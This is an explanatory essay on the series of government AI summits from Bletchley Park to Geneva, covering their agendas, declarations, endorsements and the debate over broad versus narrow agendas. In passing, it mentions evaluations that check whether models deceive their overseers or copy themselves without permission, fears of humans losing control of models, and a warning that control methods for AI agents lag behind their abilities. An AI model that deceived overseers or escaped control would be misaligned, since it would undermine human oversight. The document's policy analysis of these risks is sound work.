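# AI safety and joint projects on the agendas of government AI summits

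## What is an AI summit, and what can it produce?

The AI summits are a series of international meetings about how to govern artificial intelligence. A national government hosts each one and invites other governments, AI companies, researchers and civil-society groups. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it focused mainly on the risks of the most capable AI models. South Korea, France and India have since held one each, with agendas that also covered economic growth and access to the technology, among other subjects. Each host has had to divide a few days of ministers' time between general statements about AI risk, specific joint work such as testing models together, and aims largely unrelated to risk.

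| Date | Place | Official name | Host | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom | Declaration (28 countries and the EU) |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Leaders' declaration with an annexed statement of intent (10 countries and the EU); ministerial statement (27 countries and the EU) |
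| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | France, with India as co-chair | Statement |
| 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi | India AI Impact Summit | India | Declaration (90 countries, the EU and one UN fund) |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland | – |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | – | United Arab Emirates | – |

The Seoul summit produced several texts because it met at two levels. Leaders of a small group agreed the declaration and its annex, and ministers from a larger group agreed their own statement on the second day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The New Delhi summit was much larger. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank IAPS, lists delegates from over 100 countries and more than 20 heads of state. At that summit, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin,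 named Geneva and the United Arab Emirates as the next two venues, Hindustan Times reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*.

Much of the vocabulary of AI summits dates from the one at Bletchley. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ties the term to "today's most advanced models", so a model that counted as frontier in 2023 is now far behind. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about humans losing control of the models.

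An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might check whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, deceives its overseers, or copies itself without permission. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) identifies these capabilities as possible sources of severe risk. An AI safety institute is a government body that runs such tests and studies the risks, whatever its official name. The UK launched the first one at Bletchley. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

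### How a host makes the agenda

The host of an AI summit has typically chosen whom to invite and what to discuss, and each summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). This policy memo drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits.

The UK published five objectives on 4 September 2023, two months before its summit. Four concerned the risks and safety of frontier AI, and the fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good. France used five working groups, with more than 700 participants according to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the governance group's co-chairs Singh and Verdier, reports that the group included 29 states, 6 international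 organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil-society organisations. It also reports that the group met for seven months. India organised its summit around seven themes, including workers' skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science.

Switzerland is partway through the same process. Swiss officials helped moderate a roundtable on the summit, and an online consultation alongside it drew 55 written submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. On 12 August 2026 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, set the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the work. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva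 AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out any influence by sponsors on the agenda. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes a framework kept deliberately broad so that it can absorb new developments, and specific projects have yet to be chosen.

Officials negotiate the final text before the leaders arrive. The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states meet, recorded in *End of Written Procedure* (2025) that the member states finished their vote to endorse the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. A year later, the Council's secretariat circulated a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), nine days before the date on the final version. The two versions match almost word for word, except that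 the draft listed the endorsing countries as "A", "B" and "C". A government that wants an item in the text therefore has to secure it in the preparatory rounds, because by the time of the summit the remaining choice is mostly whether to sign.

The AI summit series has no secretariat, the standing staff that international bodies usually have to keep records and check what members have done about their promises. It also has no fixed rule for choosing hosts. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in their follow-up memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, that this informal structure was still in place in July 2026, and judged that it limits the series' long-term effect on policy. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* adds a complaint from civil society that groups outside government cannot plan for an agenda when they do not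 know who will set it.

Some continuity comes from overlap between hosts. The UK helped to run the Seoul summit, India co-chaired the Paris summit a year before hosting its own, and Parmelin said that Switzerland would work with the United Arab Emirates on the Geneva summit. But this continuity depends on goodwill, because a new host is free to drop what the last one started. Several reform proposals aim to change that, including one from Velasco and colleagues for an agenda that successive hosts would share.

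### Where the summits sit among other forums

A host also has to consider what other bodies already do. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies with the EU, wrote principles and a code of conduct for AI developers under the name Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, and the G20 group of large economies drew its own AI principles from it. The Bletchley participants welcomed all of this work, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Velasco and colleagues argued in 2025 that the summits had a niche because no other forum was devoted to the most capable systems. That argument is weaker for a summit with a very broad agenda, and since July 2026 there has also been a much larger meeting with a broad agenda, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

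The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and excludes military AI. The Dialogue also hears an annual report from a new scientific panel of 40 members. Its first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, had four themes: safe and trustworthy AI, opportunities, human rights, and gaps between countries (United Nations, 2026). All 193 UN member states can take part, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 country delegations and more than 3,000 participants attended. Unlike the summits, the Dialogue has a secretariat, which four UN bodies staff jointly. It ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, whereas a summit host seeks a text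 that governments endorse. The next session is in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit.

### Kinds of outcome

The best-known product of a summit is the declaration, a text that governments endorse at the end. For example, the New Delhi declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with its list of endorsers, uses the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages. Its signatories "take note of" an initiative six times. In diplomatic usage, taking note of an initiative is a weaker commitment than welcoming it, and much weaker than joining it. The EU's paperwork on the Paris statement carries the label "NBI", for non-binding instrument.

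A statement of intent is narrower and concerns what particular agencies will do. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU set out steps for their AI safety institutes and similar bodies. They wrote only that these steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations jointly. The institutes' Network, launched later that year, grew out of this text.

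Companies can make promises at a summit too. At Seoul, AI developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, which sets out its own rules for finding and responding to severe risks in its models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations joined in February 2025. The commitments gave governments no power to penalise a company that doesn't meet them.

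The remaining kinds of outcome involve paying someone to do something. A host can commission a report, as the UK's technology department did at Bletchley when it engaged the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair what became the International AI Safety Report, with advisers from the participating countries. It can found an institution, as the UK did with its AI Safety Institute. It can also fund a project, as the UK did at Bletchley when it joined Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others in announcing an £80 million programme to support AI work in Africa.

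None of these outputs is legally binding, but some lapse more easily than others. A declaration lapses most easily because no one's job depends on it. An institute has staff, a budget and a director who will object to closure, and a commissioned report has a chair and a deadline.

### Coordination and collaboration

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer a pair of terms that helps to sort these outcomes. By coordination they mean that several parties acknowledge a shared view, or agree to pursue a common goal independently and in parallel. By collaboration they mean that the parties pursue the goal jointly. (They use "cooperation" for both together, and concede that scholars do not agree on any of these words.)

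Their example of coordination is the Seoul ministerial statement, in which ministers "reaffirm our shared intent" to steer AI towards good uses. That sentence doesn't oblige anyone to work with anyone else. Their example of collaboration is a safety research and testing exercise that the US and UK AI safety institutes carried out together.

When the agenda item is just "AI safety", the usual result is coordination. Almost every government favours safety, and dozens of them can affirm it in one afternoon because none has to settle who will do what, with whose money, on which models. A proposal for a specific project requires governments to settle those questions, and if it produces anything, it produces joint work.

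Bletchley allows something close to a controlled comparison between general safety proposals and a specific joint project, because the host, guests and subject were the same for both. On safety in general, the countries resolved in the declaration to build "respective risk-based policies", while recognising that their approaches might differ, which is coordination almost by definition. The chair's summary only listed the more demanding general ideas for future meetings, including that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it and that voluntary commitments would in time need the force of law. Bengio's report, by contrast, was a defined job with a named chair. Every country present welcomed it, and an interim version was out in time for Seoul.

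Coordination and collaboration overlap somewhat. Bucknall and colleagues classify the Seoul statement as coordination, but in it ministers also planned to share evaluation datasets and to work out, before the Paris summit, at what point a model's risks become severe. Coordination can thus include a promise to collaborate later, and it can make it politically safer for officials to start.

Naming a project is not enough either. When the EU's member states approved the Paris statement, Italy put on record that it would decide later whether to join the "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", because too few details were available. Collaboration also carries risks that a statement of shared intent does not. Bucknall and colleagues point out that joint safety research can expose sensitive information or improve a rival's AI, so a government may sincerely support safety as a goal and still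 refuse a joint project.

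## How much of each summit's agenda went to safety?

Safety took up almost all of the programme at Bletchley Park, one of the two ministerial sessions at Seoul, part of one theme out of five at Paris, and one theme out of seven at New Delhi. Countries' endorsements did not closely follow these shares. China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but not at Seoul. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later.

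| Summit | Place of safety on the agenda | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Eight roundtables on frontier AI, then one panel on benefits | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, leaders | One of three priorities | Signed | Signed | Not invited |
| Seoul, ministers | One of two sessions | Signed | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Paris | Part of one theme in five | Refused | Refused | Signed |
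| New Delhi | One theme in seven | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

### Bletchley Park

The UK chose a narrow subject for its summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) focuses its introduction to the event on the misuse of frontier models and loss of control over them. Officials planned for only about 100 participants to keep the discussion small and focused.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme lists two sets of four roundtables for the first day. The first set covered misuse, sudden leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society, such as election disruption, bias, crime and inequality. The second covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do about the risks. Only the closing panel, on AI in education, was about benefits. On the second day, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak,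 met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, worked on next steps with other ministers.

One roundtable in eight went to wider social harms, and some participants at this first summit already wanted a broader agenda. The UK government's chair's summary records a range of views about which risks should come first. Some participants suggested that the social effects of AI may be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality, and many wanted governments to tackle current and frontier risks at the same time.

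The declaration is broader than the programme. It begins with the opportunities of AI in health, education and climate policy, then turns to familiar concerns such as fairness, privacy and bias. The signatories then gave the warning people remember, of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They said such harm is hard to prevent because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. The word "catastrophic" does not appear in the Seoul or Paris texts.

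The governments agreed on an agenda for future work. They would build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, and each would write its own policies in response, with help from evaluation metrics, testing tools and more expertise inside government. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024.

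The UK government's published list of signatories has 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. New Zealand joined in October 2024. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU backed a plan to test new models with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK government did not name China as part of that group.

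### Seoul

Those same ten countries and the EU made up the leaders' session at Seoul six months later, which South Korea and the UK co-chaired by video. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists its three priorities as safety, innovation and inclusivity, meaning a fair distribution of AI's benefits. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a few participants were to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley promises, including how they ensured that models were safe, and on what they did for innovation and inclusivity.

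Ministers met in person the next day for two sessions. In the first, on safety, they heard about the work of the national AI safety institutes and discussed an early version of the scientific report that the UK had commissioned at Bletchley. The second, called "sustainability and resilience", covered energy use, jobs, misinformation and bias. Both sessions dealt with harms, though of different kinds, so the ministers' programme shifted less towards economic opportunity than the summit's three priorities suggest.

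In their declaration, the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and recognised that developers of frontier AI have a particular responsibility. Only the ministers named any severe risks. In the collection that the Australian government published, the word "severe" appears eight times in the ministerial statement and never in the leaders' declaration or its annex. The body of the ministerial statement has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity.

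The Seoul summit had a wider agenda than Bletchley, but its ministers were more specific about severe risk. Governments at Bletchley had named areas of concern such as biotechnology, while the Seoul ministers described what a dangerous model would be able to do, for example give meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. They tied this to existing law such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also accepted a role in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries, and agreed to develop proposals on risk thresholds by the Paris summit.

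China signed the statement at Bletchley but not the one at Seoul. Before the Seoul summit, The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024) reported that the South Korean hosts had not invited China to the leaders' session but expected a senior Chinese official at the ministers' session. The Asia Business Daily lists China among the countries that attended, but MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* noted its absence from the ministers' statement. Brazil and Ireland also signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

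### Paris

France enlarged the summit and changed its focus. More than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access to AI, including in poorer countries. French officials had told CSIS well in advance that safety would be only one of five topics, as CSIS reported in *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

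In the final statement, governments set out six priorities: access, trustworthy AI, innovation, work, sustainability and international governance. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second, between "ethical" and "secure". In a three-sentence paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" (roughly, the spread of false or manipulated content). The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The statement does not mention weapons, loss of control, frontier models, or the risk thresholds on which ministers at Seoul had planned to bring proposals. CSIS concluded that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, which is slightly too strong given the "Trust and Safety"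 paragraph, though the statement does leave out severe risks.

The practical steps concerned subjects other than safety. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform for "public interest AI", meant to support shared data, open tools and technical training. The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories on jobs. They also reaffirmed their plan for the UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI.

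People who followed the preparations were not surprised by any of this, because a draft dated 30 January 2025 had leaked. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, published the draft the week before the summit, along with some harsh reactions. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, complained that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes" and had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it a wasted opportunity to build on Bletchley and Seoul. An anonymous expert wanted governments to declare that they would prepare for companies being able to build human-level AI within a few years.

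Nicolas Moës, director of the think tank The Future Society, welcomed the energy observatory as an important step and found the public interest platform promising, but asked for stronger efforts against systemic risks. Transformer itself complained that the draft did little even about present-day harms, since an observatory only studies a problem. The criticism had little effect, as the priorities and practical steps in the final statement match the leaked draft almost word for word.

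Bradley also argued that if the final text stayed close to the draft, signing it would not be in the interest of the new US administration, and the UK should then strongly consider declining as well. Both governments declined to sign.

On the day, a spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the UK had not signed the statement because it "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security". He said the government wanted more practical clarity on global governance and a better answer to "harder questions around national security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. He denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States. Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated the points about governance and national security in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added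 that the UK agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

The UK's decision was partly a protest on behalf of safety, but its complaint was about national security, which covers attacks by hostile states and terrorists much more clearly than it covers loss of control. Days after the summit, as CSIS noted, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits this narrower concern. The UK gave the same explanation from February to July, but this proves little because a government has little reason to change its public account of such a decision.

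Reuters reported on the day that the US government had not immediately explained its refusal, and The Law Gazette wrote that it had declined to. According to CSIS, the US reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If so, it objected to how much the text said about topics other than security, whereas the UK refused because it found the text too weak on security.

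The best public evidence of the American view is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that American AI would remain the world's best and the US would be other countries' preferred partner, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that it should create jobs rather than destroy them. He criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and warned that the US would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* highlighted his line that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about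 safety".

But Vance also invited other countries to partner with the US, and asked for international rules that would help AI to grow instead of strangling it. He objected to making precaution the starting point, not to international work as such. A US official who shared that view could refuse a general statement on AI safety and still agree to a specific test of whether a model helps to build weapons.

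China signed the statement, along with most of Europe and some African, Asian and Latin American countries. Counts of the signatories vary, partly because the list changed. The first version, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists Estonia twice and includes UN bodies, research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face. The list on the Canadian site adds Cambodia and has 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission.

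### New Delhi and Geneva

India's declaration has seven parts, which the hosts called "chakras". The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists them:

- wider access to the resources needed for AI
- growth and benefits for society
- security and trust
- the use of AI in research
- AI as a means of empowering people
- skills and training
- resilience, efficiency and innovation

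Safety comes under the third heading, where governments used the word "secure" instead. In the preamble, they wrote that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity".

The United States, China and the UK, whose signatures had drawn the most attention at earlier summits, all endorsed the declaration this time. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the United States and China had endorsed it when it came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that the UK did too. Russia, which had signed nothing at the first three summits, also took part, going by the headline of NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). The hosts first announced 88 endorsing countries and organisations. A later count in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI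 Impact* gives 91, and the foreign ministry's list has 92. The wording had hardly changed from the draft of nine days before, so the delay probably had more to do with collecting names than with rewriting.

Wording may partly explain why the US accepted the New Delhi declaration after refusing the Paris statement. Neither text was binding, so the declaration's voluntary character can't fully explain the change. Vikaspedia's summary mentions respect for national sovereignty, which suits a government that reportedly found Paris too multilateral. The environmental theme also changed from making AI "sustainable for people and the planet" to making it "resilient, efficient and innovative". This explanation is a guess from the texts, and there may have been diplomatic reasons unrelated to AI, such as relations with the host.

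Geneva has only a plan so far. One of the two Swiss priorities is prosperity, and the other includes the safe use of AI. On paper, that gives safety a share in half of the agenda, more than at Paris or New Delhi. But "safe use" could equally cover a bank checking its loan software for bias or a laboratory testing whether a model can escape human control. Fabiola Gianotti, who leads the preparations, and the Swiss officials around her will decide which of these it means when they choose the summit's projects.

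### Why the hosts changed the agenda

The UK kept its summit narrow so that it would complement other international work instead of repeating it. Its officials didn't deny that misinformation, bias and the automation of jobs were serious, but considered that these were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country at home. They named the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process among the forums already working on these issues. Frontier AI had no such forum.

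South Korea saw its changes to the agenda as additions to safety. At a briefing before the summit, the deputy national security adviser, Wang Yun-jong, promised to include innovation and inclusivity "on top of safety", and to discuss "how AI can contribute to humanity" as well as its risks, according to Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*. In his opening speech, quoted by CSIS, President Yoon Suk Yeol spoke of a chance to "promote AI standards and governance at the global level". The programme largely fits this view, since safety still had its own ministers' session.

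The French organisers went further and doubted the risk. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for the AI Action Summit, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and saw "no evidence" for them. The organisers also used the phrase in the summit's press kit, where they hoped to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality", but there they were referring to the public's picture of AI in general, not to any particular danger. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) introduced the event with the "unprecedented opportunities" of AI in health, education and work.

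France had an economic motive too. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to present his country as Europe's leader in AI and to announce more than €109 billion of investment. CSIS judged that the large guest list helped with this but made agreement harder. The two motives are hard to separate from outside, because a host that wants investors to attend has a reason to talk about opportunity whatever its officials believe about catastrophic risk.

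India's ministers spoke mainly of access. Announcing the declaration, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, led with the idea that AI services and technology should "reach everyone in society", and he was pleased that all the participants had accepted it. He also counted more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment as a success of the summit, NewsX reported. These are natural priorities for a country with a very large population and no company at the front of AI development. Participants at Bletchley had already raised the position of developing countries, which may lack the means to build AI but will still be affected by it.

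### Reading priorities from the texts

A summit text reflects the host's priorities much better than the guests'. Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 also signed the Paris statement. Most of them were probably willing to sign whatever reasonable text the host had prepared, with or without a passage on severe risk, since it is unlikely that all 22 came to fear catastrophic harm in 2023 and stopped fearing it within fifteen months. China, for example, signed the strongest warning of the series at Bletchley and then signed the Paris text, which lacks that warning.

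The programme is an imperfect measure of a summit's attention to safety. One theme out of seven doesn't necessarily get a seventh of the time or money, and important safety work can happen outside the official sessions. Around 100 side events accompanied the Paris summit, and researchers discussed loss of human control in detail at some of them. The International AI Safety Report came out just before the summit opened. By then, many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks at Seoul had kept that promise, according to CSIS, but none presented its framework on stage, preferring to talk about new products.

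Whether a summit took up a task set at the previous one is more informative than the tone of its statement, because tone depends on the host's taste and a government can care about a danger without mentioning it at every meeting. At Seoul, ministers from France and other countries agreed that proposals on risk thresholds should be made at the Paris summit. Neither the leaked draft nor the final version of the Paris statement mentioned thresholds. France was the host and knew about the task, so the omission was a choice, and 20 of the other countries that had accepted the task at Seoul signed the statement anyway.

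## Should a summit's agenda be broad or narrow?

A summit's host decides how many subjects the agenda will cover and, separately, whether it will present safety as a general concern or as a list of projects. At the summits so far, a narrower agenda has not meant a more specific treatment of safety, although people who complain that a summit lacks focus often assume the two go together.

| Summit | Range of subjects | Form that safety took |
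|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Narrow | Mostly general, plus a commissioned report and a plan for testing |
| Seoul | Wider | Specific: company commitments, work between institutes, a task on risk thresholds |
| Paris | Broad | General, in one short paragraph |
| New Delhi | Broadest | General in the declaration, with a planned collection of testing tools |

The Bletchley summit had the narrowest agenda, yet most of what governments agreed there was general. At Seoul they covered more subjects and were more specific about safety.

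### The case for a narrow agenda

A common argument for a narrow agenda is that other meetings already cover ethics, skills and access, so a summit that repeats these topics adds little. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly six weeks that included a G7 summit where AI executives sat with the leaders, the UN Global Dialogue, two more UN technology gatherings in Geneva and China's World AI Conference in Shanghai. *From New Delhi to Geneva*, by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, had already listed others, such as the UN's Internet Governance Forum and UNESCO's meetings on AI ethics.

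Dennis, Clifford and colleagues made a similar argument, based on who attends the summits, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. A month before the Paris summit, they wrote that China doesn't regard the G7 or the OECD as a legitimate place to make global rules, and that the UN is poorly suited to detailed technical agreements between major powers. The summits, by contrast, had involved both the United States and China from the start.

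Other forums have since taken up frontier AI too. The UN's scientific panel warned in its first report, in July 2026, that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind their fast-growing abilities. And discussing access to computing power at a forum doesn't provide that access. The argument about attendance has held up better, though it supports inviting the right people more than limiting the agenda to one subject.

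Leaders' time is also short. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, said in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* that a good consultant who was shown seven themes would advise the hosts to "push one thing, maybe two". But how much time leaders give depends partly on the agenda. Velasco and colleagues, who favour a core focus on frontier AI, concede in their 2025 memo that hosts' freedom to shape their own summits helped secure high-level attention. A president who can announce investments at a summit has a reason to put political effort into it, and might put much less into a summit about loss of control.

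The same memo partly credits a clearly defined scope for the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to stop producing and importing chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because negotiators could list the chemicals, whereas the set of frontier models changes every few months. The protocol's members also had to argue about money and fairness despite the narrow subject, and in 1990 they agreed on a fund to help developing countries give up the chemicals. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and attended all four summits, says in an interview that breakthroughs like the protocol come after many meetings where people wonder if anything was accomplished (Singh and Cuéllar, *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, 2026).

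Critics also say that broad agendas produce vague texts, and they can cite both Paris and New Delhi. IAPS described the New Delhi declaration as largely aspirational language drawn from past UN resolutions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended the Paris summit, had predicted something like this a year earlier in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. He called it "a mistake" to try to fit AI acceleration, extreme risk, inclusivity and social harms into the Indian summit. He expected watered-down results on every topic and conflict between the communities behind them. He wanted separate channels for safety and security, which he thought the United States would find less threatening because they wouldn't need broad regulation.

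The agenda's breadth may not have caused the vagueness. The French organisers doubted catastrophic risk, and would probably have written a thin paragraph on it even at a summit with two themes. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself cites a report in The Times that the US had demanded a statement that didn't mention existential risk, the environment or the UN. The final text mentioned the environment and the UN but not existential risk, and the US still refused it. The US would have raised the same objection at a narrow summit on extreme risk.

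Much of the published case for a narrow agenda also comes from a small group of people. Miailhe co-wrote the memo, as did Dennis and three of her four co-authors on the article. They know the summits well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

### The case for a broad agenda

Breadth can make a summit more legitimate. Velasco and colleagues accept that a select group can be accused of being a small club of rich countries that decides for everyone else. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not adequately included expertise from the Global South. To change that, she and several partner organisations planned to launch an AI safety research network at the New Delhi summit. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, presents the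 shift away from risk as intentional, because India wanted global discussion to turn to inclusion, access, growth and digital sovereignty, which mattered for its own development.

A broader agenda and higher attendance don't necessarily give anyone more influence. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, cite a count of 600,000 participants at New Delhi, but complain that the main discussions excluded civil society while technology executives took part. The dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute (2026) described a similar problem at Paris, where public interest AI was formally on the agenda but the lasting news was President Macron's promotion of French companies.

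A defender of the Paris approach can point to the events held around the summit. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, by a member of the French steering committee, credits the wider agenda with a week of side events for thousands of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes some of the same activity less favourably, saying that participants had to present their work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city because the official programme had no room for it.

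Another argument for breadth is that most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so they need some other reason to attend. In an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Trisha Ray quotes a speech by S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's IT ministry. He said AI was probably the last chance for countries of the Global South to become rich before their populations age. An official with that view would have little reason to attend a meeting devoted to other countries' models.

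Velasco said in her interview with Transformer that such countries needn't attend the hardest discussions. She sees no incentive for an AI superpower to discuss the national security side of AI with a country at the opposite end of AI development. This may underrate the bargaining power of countries that buy AI. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who propose that countries such as India, Brazil, Japan and South Africa make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits. If enough of them did, a safety summit would need them there.

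Supporters of breadth also say that access and present harms matter to far more people than hypothetical catastrophes do. The consultations before the UN Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, give this claim mixed support. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first, while most of the others put safety first. This suggests that the preference for access is especially strong among the people who negotiate summit texts. It doesn't show worldwide demand for another summit like Bletchley, because the respondents chose to take part and "safety" in UN usage covers much more than severe risk.

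Broad agendas have not done much about present harms either. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty International found no concrete commitments at New Delhi to stop destructive practices, and pointed to the continued use of AI in predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions. Human rights groups and people worried about extreme risk thus share a complaint about the broad summits, though they would write very different agendas.

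Ray thinks safety should be part of every summit theme instead of having one of its own. She gives the example of an AI system that advises small farmers. If its developers train it for average accuracy, it may fail in extreme weather, when a confident wrong forecast does the most damage. The example supports her view for everyday reliability, but less so for the risks of frontier models, because a working group on agriculture won't test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

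Cuéllar makes the best argument for a broad agenda, which is that breadth serves safety. He argues that people who already have good doctors and schools can concentrate on the harm AI might do, while billions of others reasonably want to know how it will benefit them. Governments have to take those hopes seriously before they can hold a global conversation about risk. A broad agenda could also allow a trade in which countries receive computing power or training and support testing rules in return, but no summit has produced one. At Paris and New Delhi, governments endorsed wider access without asking for anything on severe risk in exchange.

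### General declarations or specific projects

Governments can use a declaration to name a danger before anyone knows what to do about it, and officials can cite the declaration when they ask for money or authority. Bletchley is the best example. Once ministers there had agreed that nobody fully understood frontier models, an international report on the science was an easy next step.

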